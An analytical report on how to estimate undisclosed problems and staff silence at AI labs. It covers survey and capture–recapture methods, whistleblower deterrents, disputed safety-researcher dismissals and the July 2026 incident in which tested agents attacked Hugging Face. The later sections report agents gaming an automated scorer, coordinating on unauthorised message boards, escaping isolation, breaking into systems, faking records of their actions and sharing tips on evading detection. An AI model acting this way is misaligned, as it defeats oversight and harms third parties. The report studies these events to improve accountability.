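Their estimate of hidden fraud could still be too high because they use "fraud" loosely. Dyck and colleagues acknowledge that the cases are allegations that companies settled out of court, without proof of intent, and that restated accounts are not a measure of fraud. If nervous auditors made former Andersen clients restate accounts that they would have accepted from other companies, the scrutiny created some of the extra cases instead of revealing them, and the true *d* is higher than estimated.

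The 10% figure also depends on which detection rate is used. In an average year, shareholder lawsuits caught 3.4% of companies. Dividing that by the pooled rate of 33% gives 10%, but dividing it by the lawsuits' own detection rate of 47% gives 7%. Dyck and colleagues make the reasonable judgement that the pooled rate is better, because a new auditor wouldn't uncover something like price-fixing, which makes 47% too high.

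Other definitions give very different totals. In *The prevalence and price distorting effects of undetected financial misrepresentation*, Alawadhi, Karpoff and colleagues (2020) use a model built from regulators' enforcement actions to estimate that 22.3% of listed companies misrepresent their finances. Dyck and colleagues' own figure for misreported accounts, excluding clerical errors, is 41%.

This method needs many similar organisations, only some of which come under sudden scrutiny. There are only a handful of frontier labs, so a scandal at one of them would give a ratio of two tiny numbers, and a scandal that made people suspicious of all of them would leave no comparison group.

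A regulator or an embedded evaluator could create the shock on purpose, using projects within a lab instead of whole companies. Suppose they randomly pick 40 of a lab's 200 projects for intensive review and find serious problems that already existed in 12 of them (30%). Over the same period, ordinary reporting reveals such problems in 16 of the other 160 (10%). The estimate of *d* is then 10% divided by 30%, or one-third. Random selection makes the two groups comparable on average, whereas Dyck and colleagues had to argue that theirs were. The evaluators would need wide access and a list of projects, and no evaluator appears to have tried this by late 2026.

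### Counting the overlap between two lists

To estimate how many fish live in a lake, ecologists catch some, mark them and put them back. Later they catch some more and see what fraction have marks. This method, called capture–recapture, also works for incidents if two groups have looked for them separately.

Suppose a lab discloses 30 incidents, outsiders find 20, and 6 are on both lists. The outsiders have found 6 of the lab's 30, or 20%. If they also found 20% of all the incidents, then their 20 incidents are a fifth of the total:

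estimated total = 30 × 20 / 6 = 100

The two lists contain 44 different incidents between them, so another 56 are on neither. The lab has disclosed an estimated 30% of the total.

Chance alone could change this estimate a lot. If the overlap had been 4, the estimated total would be 150, and if it had been 9, the total would be about 67.

The more serious weakness is that the calculation requires the lists to be independent, meaning that an incident on one list is no more likely than any other to be on the second. In practice some incidents are much more conspicuous than others. Imagine that there are really 300 incidents, of which 60 are conspicuous, such as a model breaking into another company's systems, and 240 are obscure, such as a safeguard that failed for a week without anyone exploiting it. The lists might look like this:

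| | Real number | Lab discloses | Outsiders find | Expected on both lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conspicuous | 60 | 24 | 15 | 6 |
| Obscure | 240 | 6 | 5 | about 0.1 |
| Total | 300 | 30 | 20 | about 6 |

Even if the lists are independent within each row, the outsider sees the same 30, 20 and 6 as before and estimates 100 incidents when there are 300. Nearly all of the overlap comes from conspicuous incidents, so the estimate mostly leaves out the obscure ones. If she could first sort the incidents into these two groups, her estimate for the 60 conspicuous ones would be about right. But there would probably be no overlap among the obscure ones, and she couldn't estimate their number because the method divides by the overlap.

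Copying between lists has the same effect. If journalists learn about incidents from the lab's own reports, the overlap grows and the estimate shrinks. The estimate is too high if being on one list makes an incident less likely to be on the other, for instance because outsiders don't bother to record what a lab has already admitted. It is also too high if the outsider comparing the lists doesn't recognise that a vague description in a risk report and a detailed news story are about the same incident.

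Usable overlap between lists can be hard to get, as the hospital data show. Classen and colleagues found 354, 35 and 4 events with their three methods, and these counts add up to exactly the reported total of 393. Either no event was on more than one list or they assigned each event to a single method. Either way, the published totals don't allow a capture–recapture estimate.

Some data for applying this method to AI labs were already public in late 2026. Companies disclosed incidents in their risk reports, and public collections such as the AI Incident Database recorded cases that outsiders knew about. But those collections rely heavily on news stories, which often start from a company's own announcement. Many internal incidents also leave no trace outside the lab, so outsiders can't list them, and the overlap between the two lists can't be used to estimate their number. An embedded evaluator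 could make a much better second list by searching a lab's records before seeing which incidents the lab had logged.

### Surveys that protect the respondent

The first three methods count problems. A survey can instead ask employees directly whether they are keeping a problem to themselves, but someone who is afraid to tell her manager may also be afraid to admit it in a survey. Two techniques let her answer without revealing anything definite about herself.

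In randomised response, chance supplies some of the answers. Each employee privately rolls a die before answering the question "In the past year, have you kept a serious safety concern from everyone who could act on it?" If she rolls a one she must answer "yes", if she rolls a six she must answer "no", and otherwise she tells the truth. A "yes" therefore doesn't show that she has withheld anything. But the researcher knows that about a sixth of employees had to say "yes" and that two-thirds answered honestly, so if *s* is the share who have withheld a concern:

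share answering "yes" = 1/6 + (2/3) × *s*

If 30% answer "yes", *s* is 20%. This protection makes the estimate less precise. With 300 respondents, the margin of error is about 8 percentage points either way, compared with about 4.5 for a direct question that everyone answered honestly.

In a list experiment, employees say how many statements on a list are true of them without saying which, so they don't need dice. Half of them, chosen at random, see four harmless statements, such as "I have worked on a weekend this month". The other half see the same four plus a statement that they have withheld a concern. If the averages are 1.9 and 2.1, about 20% have withheld one. This estimate is even less precise than one from the dice method. If individual answers typically differ from the average by about one statement, 300 respondents give a margin of error of about 23 points, which makes the 20%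 nearly worthless. A margin of 5 points would require around 6,000 people, almost certainly more than the safety staff of any lab.

Gervais and Najle (2018), in *How Many Atheists Are There?*, used list experiments with two national samples of 2,000 American adults each. Their best estimate was that 26% of adults were atheists, compared with 3 to 11% in telephone polls. They were more than 99% sure that the true figure was above 11%, but only about 80% sure that it was above 20%. Even with thousands of respondents, the technique gave good evidence that some atheists were hiding their disbelief, but only a rough estimate of how many.

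*Monitoring Harassment in Organizations* (2023), by Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues, describes a phone survey of workers at a large Bangladeshi clothing manufacturer. In some interviews, the survey automatically recorded a random subset of answers as complaints, so a recorded complaint did not prove that the worker had made one. After the researchers corrected for the automatic complaints, reports of physical harassment were 290% higher than with ordinary questions, reports of sexual harassment 271% higher, and reports of threatening behaviour 45% higher.

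These techniques fail if people don't follow the instructions. Some who roll a one will refuse to say "yes" because they don't want to look guilty of something they haven't done. In the die example, if half of the people who roll a one refuse and everyone else complies, the estimate falls from 20% to 7.5%. Recording the random answers automatically, as in Bangladesh, avoids this problem. A list experiment can go wrong if the sensitive statement changes how people answer the others. It can also go wrong if all five statements are true of someone, since her answer then reveals that the sensitive one is true.

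The result also isn't quite a reporting rate, because the survey counts a concern ten times if ten employees withhold it. It would help to add a second protected question about whether people had any serious concern. If 30% did and 20% withheld one, about two-thirds of the people with a concern withheld at least one. No survey of this kind can find problems that staff haven't noticed.

Such a survey is the most practical of the four methods because an outsider could run it without a lab's records. She would need a representative sample of staff, and they would have to trust her. The company has a full list of its employees, but they may not trust a survey it sends. If she recruits them herself, for example through professional networks, those who reply may be the most worried or the most loyal. Some surveys of lab staff existed by late 2026, but none appears to have used either technique.

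## What do AI lab staff say in public, and what discourages them from saying more?

Many people who work at frontier labs talk openly about the dangers of AI. In July 2026 more than 1,300 people, some of them executives, signed a statement called *Pacing the Frontier*, which OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed. When Jacob Coxon resigned in September, people who still worked at Anthropic publicly agreed with Coxon.

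This is good evidence that lab staff aren't simply too frightened to speak. But a researcher who believes that AI might kill billions of people can say so every week without ever mentioning that a safety test at her own company went badly.

### Opinions are easier to share than facts

The engineer who found that her company's model refuses only 80% of dangerous requests could have signed *Pacing the Frontier* without mentioning the result. If her employer was one of the two that endorsed the statement, signing would have carried very little risk for her, but outsiders would have learned very little about her lab from it. Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 20% chance that a lab has a serious hidden problem, and that 40% of staff would sign at a lab with such a problem, compared with 35% at a lab without one. Learning that a randomly chosen employee signed would raise the outsider's estimate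 to only 22%.

Some statements are riskier for employees to sign because they contradict their employer's position. In September 2024, more than 100 current and former employees of frontier labs backed SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that OpenAI and Meta opposed and the governor later vetoed. People who contradict their employer probably mean what they say. But their letter expressed a general belief that the most powerful models might soon pose severe risks, and nobody could use it to check anything about a particular lab.

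When Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI in May 2024, he wrote that his team had struggled to get enough computing power. He co-led the superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. OpenAI had promised the team a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by mid-2023. Fortune soon reported, citing unnamed sources, that the team never got that much. Because OpenAI pledged a specific share, someone with access to its records could check whether it kept the promise.

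Surveys of staff also tend to collect opinions. In *The AI expectations gap*, which Anthropic published in October 2026, 91% of the staff who responded expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of American adults. The two groups largely agreed about what AI could already do. The forecasts concern how capable AI will become, not whether Anthropic's safeguards work. The 91% also leaves out staff who didn't respond. If half the staff had responded, for example, the share among all staff could be anywhere from 46% to 96%, although people who ignore a survey rarely differ that much from those who answer it.

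Outside groups can ask more awkward questions, but they have trouble reaching a representative sample. The AI Whistleblower Initiative, which supports insiders who want to raise concerns, has surveyed some of them. People who answer its survey have probably thought about speaking up more than their colleagues have, so their answers are better evidence of what the obstacles are than of how many employees face them.

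### The people who speak are unusual

The June 2024 *Right to Warn* letter, as VentureBeat reproduced it, had thirteen signatories, eleven of them current or former OpenAI employees. All four who still worked at OpenAI signed anonymously. The only signatory who gave his name while still working at a lab was Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, and he said he had nothing he wanted to warn about at his current or former employers. The other six named signatories had already left the labs they criticised.

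Former employees can talk more freely, but what they know goes out of date quickly. Someone who left a year ago may never have used a model the company now sells.

Staff who speak publicly also end up describing the views of colleagues who don't. In August, Fortune (2024) reported an estimate by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, that nearly half of the roughly 30 people who worked on long-term safety there had left. He couldn't speak for all of them, but he suspected they shared his view that OpenAI was fairly close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can, and wasn't ready for the consequences. He may well have been right about his colleagues, but readers' main source on why a dozen or so people had left was one of the most worried among them.

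Worried people are probably over-represented among staff who resign publicly or contact journalists. But anyone who thought building powerful AI was indefensible would probably not have joined a lab, so staff overall may be less worried than equally knowledgeable outsiders. It isn't clear which effect is larger.

### A contract that staff could not mention

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise the company or mention that the agreement existed. Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that people who refused to sign could lose shares they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused, although he expected to lose shares that made up about 85% of his family's wealth.

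The secrecy clause made the non-disparagement clause much more misleading. Outsiders who knew that OpenAI's former staff had promised not to criticise the company would have given little weight to their lack of criticism. Because the contract was secret, outsiders had no reason to think that these former staff were reporting unusually few of their concerns.

After the Vox story, Altman said that he was embarrassed, that he hadn't known about the threat to people's shares, and that OpenAI had never carried it out. Vox then published company documents, with his signature, that gave OpenAI the power to carry out the threat. The South China Morning Post reported that OpenAI agreed, after some resistance, to release former employees from the agreements. OpenAI made an exception where it had also promised not to criticise the employee, so a few people may have remained bound.

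Jacob Hilton, one of the people OpenAI released from the contract, had left the company about a year earlier and said he had signed it only to keep his shares. Within two weeks of his release, he signed *Right to Warn*. This suggests the contract had kept at least one person quiet. But both leaders of the superalignment team had also just resigned, and reporters were paying attention, so his release may not have been the only reason he spoke out.

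Like OpenAI, Anthropic had included non-disparagement clauses in some of its past agreements with departing staff. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, acknowledged this in July 2024 and said the company would not enforce the clauses against anyone who raised safety concerns.

*Right to Warn* asked for an end to these clauses and a promise not to retaliate against people who publicly share confidential information about risks after other routes have failed. OpenAI agreed in reply that rigorous debate was crucial and pointed to its anonymous "integrity hotline" and its Safety and Security Committee, according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024). Both are inside the company, so they don't help someone who has already tried every internal route.

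### Shares, jobs and lawsuits

Hilton said OpenAI deserved credit for dropping the clauses, but that staff might still fear "being fired and sued for damages". Even without such clauses, an employee can have a lot of money at stake. Suppose she has $2 million of shares she will receive only if she stays, and she thinks there is a 10% chance OpenAI will dismiss her for criticising it in public. Her expected loss is $200,000, before counting her salary. If her criticism also lowered the value of the shares by 1%, she would lose another $20,000 at most. So she has much more reason to worry about losing her job than about damaging the company's value.

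Finding a comparable job could be hard, because only a handful of companies build frontier models. Someone who specialises in testing whether those models can be controlled may have at most five possible employers, all of which would have heard of her.

But some of OpenAI's best-known critics have done very well. Leike joined Anthropic within weeks of resigning. Kokotajlo founded the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, and Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom OpenAI dismissed in 2024, started an investment fund. A senior researcher with rare skills can probably criticise one lab and still find work at another. These examples are much less reassuring for a contractor or a programme manager. Outsiders are also less likely to hear about critics whose careers went badly.

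### Warnings that contain secrets

Employees can't explain some safety problems without revealing how a product works. On 1 September 2026, the technology publication The Information reported concerns about whether OpenAI could monitor its new Astra model, and described the technique behind the model as secret. A detailed explanation of why Astra was hard to monitor would probably have had to include how OpenAI built it, which competitors would want to know. Even an employee who doesn't care about her company's profits may not want to help a less careful rival move faster.

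An AI lab employee who speaks publicly can leave out the sensitive parts, but she has to decide which parts those are, and her employer may later disagree.

*Right to Warn* points out that many of these dangers also break no law. A bank clerk who discovers a fraud can point to a law against it, but a researcher who thinks her company monitors its models too little has to persuade people that the risk is serious and that her managers have misjudged it, and she may be wrong.

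Two OpenAI employees seem to have been in this position. Months before the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face, they warned executives that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to move quickly so that the models could ship on time. *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) describes the letter from members of Congress that gives this account, citing the New York Times. The employees did speak up to people who could act, but if they had then gone to a journalist, they would have had no crime to report and, at that point, no victims.

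### Research that the company reviews

Lab researchers usually can't publish their work without the company's approval, and several who left OpenAI complained that approval had become harder to get. Kokotajlo said in 2024 that research about the risks of AGI faced a "chilling effect" and that the company's communications and lobbying staff had a growing influence over what was appropriate to publish. Miles Brundage, who advised OpenAI on its readiness for AGI, left that October and said the company had put increasingly tight limits on what he could say in published research, Fortune (2024) reported. Tom Cunningham, who studied the economic effects of AI, left in 2025, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research*.

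OpenAI denied suppressing research and said it had expanded its economic work. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, told staff that the company should discuss hard subjects. But he said that because the company releases AI as well as studying it, people expect it to take responsibility for the outcomes. This position is reasonable, but a manager could use it to hold back almost any discouraging result until the company has a solution.

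Three similar complaints from different parts of the company are more convincing than one, but all of them come from people who were unhappy enough to leave. OpenAI could check the complaints fairly easily by comparing the papers that staff submitted for approval with the published versions, and by counting those that were never published, but nobody else can do this.

Brundage also left because people often dismiss warnings from the AI industry as hype. An employee who says her company's product could be catastrophic may sound as if she is advertising it. So even if the company lets her speak, she may reasonably think few people will believe her until she quits.

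### Loyalty to the mission

Someone who joined a lab to make AI safe may stay quiet for the same reason. If she thinks her employer is more careful than its competitors, she may worry that even correct criticism could make the world more dangerous by damaging the lab. She may also think she can do more good by staying where she can influence decisions. In the model where an employee speaks if *p* × *B* exceeds *C*, this kind of loyalty mostly reduces *B*, the value she puts on the change that speaking would bring, and protecting her from retaliation would not affect that value.

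It is hard to say how common this is, because the same belief could also lead people to argue more forcefully inside the company. Even people who leave are often fairly loyal to the company. Brundage showed Altman a draft of his farewell post and thanked him for his comments. Three safety staff whom OpenAI dismissed in October 2026 wrote afterward that they wanted to defend the open culture the company had prized.

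### The dismissals of October 2026

On 1 October 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face breach, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR, which was conducting an independent investigation. Wang was a programme manager on the safety team. OpenAI said the three had mishandled sensitive information outside its established procedures.

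A week later, the fired researchers published a four-page letter. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026) says they addressed it to three of OpenAI's oversight bodies, including its Safety and Security Committee. They denied leaking to The Information about Astra or acting improperly in their dealings with METR. They feared that OpenAI would use their dismissals to justify ending its work with METR or giving outside auditors much less access.

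*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that each of them also posted an account of what happened. Korbak wrote, "Talking to METR was my job." He said OpenAI told him verbally, not in writing, that it was dismissing him because of how he had communicated with METR. A security guard then took his badge and walked him out.

Wang said OpenAI told her the reason was that she had gone into an executive's email. The company had given her access for recruiting, and she had asked the IT department to remove it when she no longer needed it, but IT hadn't finished doing so. She said she had opened the email by accident and reported it within minutes, according to *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026), an opinion piece by Karl Koch of the AI Whistleblower Initiative, with Alex Turner and Amber Scorah.

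Balesni had been working with other companies on a commitment to keep AI systems' reasoning understandable to the people monitoring it. He said OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he was "speaking too much to third party safety organizations". The letter said he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Balesni believes OpenAI dismissed the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

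OpenAI rejected this on 9 October. CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026) reports the company's statement that a thorough investigation had found violations of clear policies. BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI researchers say they were fired over safety warnings* (2026) quotes it describing "a significant breach of trust" that went beyond what the three had disclosed. OpenAI said the decisions had nothing to do with raising safety concerns or speaking out, and that it does not dismiss anyone for raising concerns. It told Fortune it had found a pattern of misconduct, and did not link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face breach. It also praised the three for being willing to challenge ideas, and said it was finalising contracts with outside safety assessors.

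More details came out later in October. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026) reports that the company suspected the three of leaking model designs to an outside expert over Signal, an encrypted messaging app. Constantin writes that OpenAI reportedly checked their personal phones and found that they had turned on disappearing messages in chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. The three say they never shared OpenAI's confidential information outside the company.

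### Which account is more convincing?

Disappearing messages fit both accounts. Someone leaking would want to leave no record, but so would many security-conscious people gossiping or making dinner plans. If the messages are gone, OpenAI may be unable to show that they contained secrets, and the three can't disprove it.

Greenblatt also had more access than an ordinary outsider. He was one of the three people who investigated the Hugging Face breach for METR, working at OpenAI's offices (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). So OpenAI had chosen to show him some confidential material, but its staff weren't necessarily free to tell him about anything else, such as the design of a new model.

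OpenAI did have good reason to worry about leaks. The Information had just written about one of its secret techniques, and Free Press Journal reports that the dismissals followed the arrest of an OpenAI engineer for allegedly bugging an executive meeting room. There is no suggestion that the three were involved in that, but a company in this position might well become stricter with everyone. OpenAI also later signed agreements with four outside assessors, in November, so the outcome feared in the letter has not fully come about.

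OpenAI has not publicly given a specific example of a secret that any of the researchers shared, which counts in their favour. Korbak and Balesni say the reasons they heard for the dismissals were about talking too freely to outside safety organisations, but talking to such organisations was at least partly their job. Koch and his co-authors stress that the dismissals came to light two days after OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed a White House accord that commits companies to working with an independent auditor or evaluator. The contrast is embarrassing for OpenAI, but it is weak evidence of motive because the investigation had presumably begun before the accord.

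Both accounts could be partly true. The three may have broken a rule that other employees broke too, and OpenAI may have enforced it against them because they were inconvenient. The best test would be whether employees who handled similar information in similar ways, but had raised no safety concerns, kept their jobs.

A similar dispute arose when OpenAI dismissed Aschenbrenner in April 2024. According to Transformer's *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board*, he had sent the board a memo about the company's security, received an official warning for it, and later heard that the memo was a major reason for his dismissal. Immediately before the dismissal, he had shared a document about safety measures with outside researchers, which he called "totally normal at OpenAI at the time". OpenAI said that the concerns he raised had not led to his departure. In both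 2024 and 2026, the argument was largely about what staff could share with outside researchers.

### What OpenAI has not disclosed

As of late October 2026, OpenAI had not said publicly what information the three mishandled, who received it, which policy they broke, or whether the company had evidence of what was in the Signal messages. On 29 October, twenty House Democrats led by Greg Casar of Texas wrote to Altman to ask what the three had shared, with whom, and why that justified dismissing them. They also asked whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns or for talking to safety groups or oversight bodies, and they asked Altman to promise not to dismiss whistleblowers who share safety information. They gave the company until 13 November to answer.

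OpenAI may have decent reasons for saying little. An employer often can't discuss a dismissal without exposing private facts about the employee or risking a lawsuit. If someone did leak a model design, describing the leak in detail could make it worse. But OpenAI could show the evidence to an independent person, such as a retired judge, who could then say publicly whether it supports the company's account.

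A lawsuit could also reveal documents, but this is slow, and the public often hears the accusation long before the evidence. A former engineer at xAI, the AI company that Elon Musk founded, filed a suit in June 2026, but its claims are allegations, not established facts.

### Why a disputed dismissal can deter people either way

Suppose another OpenAI researcher is thinking of telling an outside evaluator about a flaw in a test. The value she expects from speaking, *p* × *B*, is 20, and losing her job would cost her 500. Before October she thought there was a 1% chance of being fired, so the expected cost *C* was 5 and she would have spoken.

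If she believes her three former colleagues, she now thinks OpenAI dismisses people for working closely with evaluators. She might raise her estimate of the chance to 10%, which makes *C* 50, so she says nothing.

If she believes OpenAI instead, she thinks they broke a rule about sensitive information. But she doesn't know exactly what they did, so she can't be sure she won't do it too. If she raises her estimate of the chance to only 5%, *C* is 25, and she still says nothing.

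In the second case, a clear explanation could bring her estimate back down to about 1%. If OpenAI said, for example, that the three had sent diagrams of an unreleased model to a personal account, she would know how to avoid being dismissed too. So a company that dismisses people for good reasons but keeps those reasons to itself can silence staff who have done nothing wrong.

Deterrence can be useful. If the three did leak model designs, OpenAI would want other employees to be more careful, and most people who worry about dangerous technology spreading should want that too. Deterrence does harm when employees can't tell a leak from a permitted conversation and so avoid both.

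The dismissals may also have encouraged some people to speak up. Staff have now seen that members of Congress and the national press pay attention when OpenAI dismisses safety researchers, which might make speaking up seem less futile. An employee who already meant to leave could be quite tempted to do it.

### How to tell whether staff went quiet

The three researchers say in their letter that the way people talked about their dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak. They presumably heard this from friends at the company, so it is some evidence, but they have an obvious interest in saying it and nobody has published any figures. Wang's warning that other employees "could be next" is a prediction.

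Outside evaluators could check some of this from their own records. Suppose OpenAI's staff sent them 100 messages a week before October and 60 afterwards, while messages from staff at another lab fell from 100 to 90. If both labs would otherwise have followed the same trend, the dismissals prevented about 30 messages a week. Evaluators could also check whether the messages had become blander by counting how many mentioned a problem the evaluators didn't already know about.

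According to the House Democrats' letter, OpenAI had paused training, testing and tool use for its most capable models by late October, which complicates the comparison. Staff who run fewer tests find fewer problems, so they could send fewer messages even if nobody was afraid. It would help to compare OpenAI teams that had regular contact with outside safety groups with teams that did not, provided the pause affected them equally. If concerns fell much more among the teams with regular contact, fear would be the more likely explanation.

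A survey could measure this more directly, using randomised response so that no answer identifies anyone. The most useful question would be whether, since 1 October, the employee had withheld a safety concern that she would have raised before. Her answer would depend on her memory and on a guess about what she would have done, and people who disliked the dismissals might exaggerate. Asking every few months only whether employees had withheld a concern would avoid most of these problems, but OpenAI would have needed to start before the dismissals to have a baseline.

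## What did outsiders miss when lab records were later opened?

Occasionally some of a lab's private records become public, and people can compare what outsiders believed with what insiders knew. The fullest case so far is the July 2026 incident in which AI agents OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

### How the Hugging Face story came out

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can break into software. Some of its tasks were impossible, and agents that got stuck on them looked for ways to cheat. OpenAI had meant to isolate them from each other and from the internet, but the agents set up a message board on an internal system and used it to plan together.

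Hugging Face announced on 16 July that someone had broken into its systems. OpenAI contacted the company the next day as a customer worried about its own data. OpenAI found evidence on 20 July that its own agents were involved, and said so publicly on 21 July.

The rest came out in stages. On 5 August OpenAI staff gave a talk at Black Hat, a security conference, and Willison (2026) turned it into a chronology in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*. On 26 August OpenAI published a technical report, and Wijk and colleagues published the investigation by METR and Redwood Research. Seetharaman and Satter (2026) then reported on a separate incident for Reuters in *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*. By 10 September volunteers had traced likely agent activity to at least 14 websites, according to Axios' *Researchers playing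 rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026).

| When it happened | What happened | Who at OpenAI knew | How the public learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | Agents used an internal message board and reached the internet without permission | An internal team saw some of it | Message boards: Black Hat talk, 5 August. That a team had noticed: OpenAI, 26 August |
| May to early July | Agents made over 15,000 edits to a German wiki | Unclear. Possibly some staff in June, and officials some weeks before September | Seetharaman and Satter, 4 September |
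| 27 June | A security alert led responders to the message board | On-call staff, who let the test continue | OpenAI, 26 August |
| 5 July | Responders found that agents had taken control of an internal service | Incident responders, but their leaders didn't know about the message board | OpenAI, 26 August |
| 8–13 July | About 1,200 agents used a new message board, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face | Apparently nobody until 20 July | The attack: Hugging Face, 16 July. OpenAI's role: OpenAI, 21 July. The number of agents: Wijk and colleagues, 26 August |
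| 13–19 July | Agents broke into more of OpenAI's own systems | Security staff, from 19 July | Black Hat talk, 5 August |
| Mostly unclear | Agents posted on at least 10 more websites | Unclear | Volunteers, around 9 September, with much still unconfirmed |

In late July, outsiders had no way to know that the trouble had started in May or that OpenAI's staff had investigated it twice before the attack.

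### What OpenAI's staff had already seen

OpenAI's agents were inside Hugging Face's systems from 11 to 13 July, but nobody at OpenAI seems to have realised this for another week. The company disclosed its role in the attack a day after finding the evidence, so the delay was mostly because it hadn't known.

The earlier warning signs are harder to classify. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that an internal team had seen activity on a message board in late May, but that the board and its significance were "not apparent to the leaders" who handled the incident on 5 July. This leaves open whether the team kept the observation to itself, which would be employee silence, or told someone who didn't pass it on, which wouldn't be.

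On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alarm, responders traced it to agents using the message board, and the on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop. Eight days later, the leaders responsible for a related incident did not know that the board existed. This looks like structural secrecy, the problem Vaughan described at NASA, rather than insider silence, because people had found the information but it didn't reach those who needed it. OpenAI rebuilt the affected system, which happened to wipe the message board, and resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July, but the agents had a new board the next day.

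The alert of 27 June looks more obvious in hindsight than it was at the time, since on-call staff presumably deal with many false alarms. But OpenAI concedes that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". Executives had also heard two employees' warnings about poor monitoring months earlier, so people with the power to act knew of at least one relevant concern.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* drew its account of these missed warnings from OpenAI's own technical report. An outsider who relied only on Hugging Face's records could have learned a lot about the attack but nothing about the alert of 27 June.

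### Six days at OpenAI's offices

OpenAI brought in Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who was on contract to METR. They agreed terms on 29 July and spent six days at OpenAI's offices instead of the planned two. OpenAI invited them back twice, first so it could answer questions about how it had put together the data, and then so it could give them a more complete set. The number of agent transcripts available to them grew from about 285 to about 1,300, and they revised their report substantially after each return visit. If OpenAI had held them to the original two days, the public would have got a much thinner account.

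The agreement limited the investigation in several ways.

- **Period.** OpenAI set the dates as 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the data came from 7 July onwards. This left out the message boards that agents had used since May and the later break-in to OpenAI's own systems.
- **Questions.** There were seven: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they concealed anything, whether they worked together, and whether the test itself contributed to their behaviour. OpenAI added the last one. The agreement excluded the quality of OpenAI's safeguards and of its own investigation. The investigators also didn't examine whether the incident was part of a broader pattern.
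- **Redaction.** OpenAI could remove any non-public information except a general description of the investigation's scope and terms. It removed some figures and some context about how the main model was trained. It also allowed only thirty verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning, whereas the private version of the report had over a hundred.

According to the statement at the front of the report, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions beyond the redactions explicitly noted. This is fairly reassuring about the seven questions, but not about the excluded ones, because the report drew no conclusions about them.

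METR depends on good relations with AI companies, and Wijk and colleagues also disclose that they worried their report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in after future incidents. They say this worry affected judgement calls they made while drafting, editing and negotiating redactions, but they stand by their substantive claims. The effect was probably on tone and emphasis, and probably favoured OpenAI. METR deserves credit for admitting the influence, since few readers could have detected it.

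The investigators also called OpenAI "very forthcoming" and said the exercise set an excellent precedent. Nine of the company's researchers talked to them in some depth, and the company shared over a thousand transcripts that it said were unredacted. To test whether the transcripts were complete, the investigators picked 100 messages at random from the message board and looked for the agents that wrote them. They concluded that the agents in their data accounted for well over 95% of the board's activity in that period. This is good evidence that OpenAI didn't hide a large part of what happened during the week the investigation covered.

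Critics objected mainly to the terms of METR's access. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, reports that the policy researcher Peter Wildeford thought the terms made a genuinely independent investigation impossible. David Krueger of the University of Montreal said that METR's access was "entirely at OpenAI's discretion". METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth roughly $400,000.

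Investigators can have the records and still miss something important in them. The transcripts were far too long for three people to read, so the investigators gave much of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. They found that these agents made errors and tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent they were reviewing. The investigators did not notice the model lying to them, but they weren't confident that they would have noticed if it had.

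The investigation revealed some alarming facts that outsiders had missed, such as the number of agents involved and their attempts to fake the records of their own actions. Other findings were more reassuring. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive people and were mostly trying to fool an automated scorer. News reports had commonly said that the agents attacked Hugging Face to steal the test answers, but Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, quotes the investigators saying that the agents already had a way to produce the answers. They mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked.

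### A pattern in a footnote

Several OpenAI researchers told the investigators that the models had shown a general tendency to set up unauthorised message boards since at least May. Their account appeared only in a footnote, though it bore directly on whether the incident was part of a pattern, a question the investigation didn't cover.

On the same day, OpenAI wrote that it had seen "rare cases" in which agents without the proper tools found other ways to collaborate during training. Both descriptions could be true. If agents did this in one run out of 10,000, it would be rare, but a company would see it a hundred times in a million runs.

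In a conversation the company had arranged, these researchers told outsiders what they had seen, and the scope of the investigation determined how much of this the public heard. They may be less open next time, since OpenAI's October dismissals included two people who had worked on its own investigation.

### The German wiki

In late August, Sydney Von Arx of the AI safety nonprofit Nightingale, the researcher Cormac Slade Byrd and others were searching the web for signs of unauthorised AI agents. They found more than 15,000 edits by agents on DseWiki, a nearly abandoned German site for programmers. The agents had been swapping tips on how to cheat at their tasks and avoid detection. About half of them used names that suggested a link to OpenAI.

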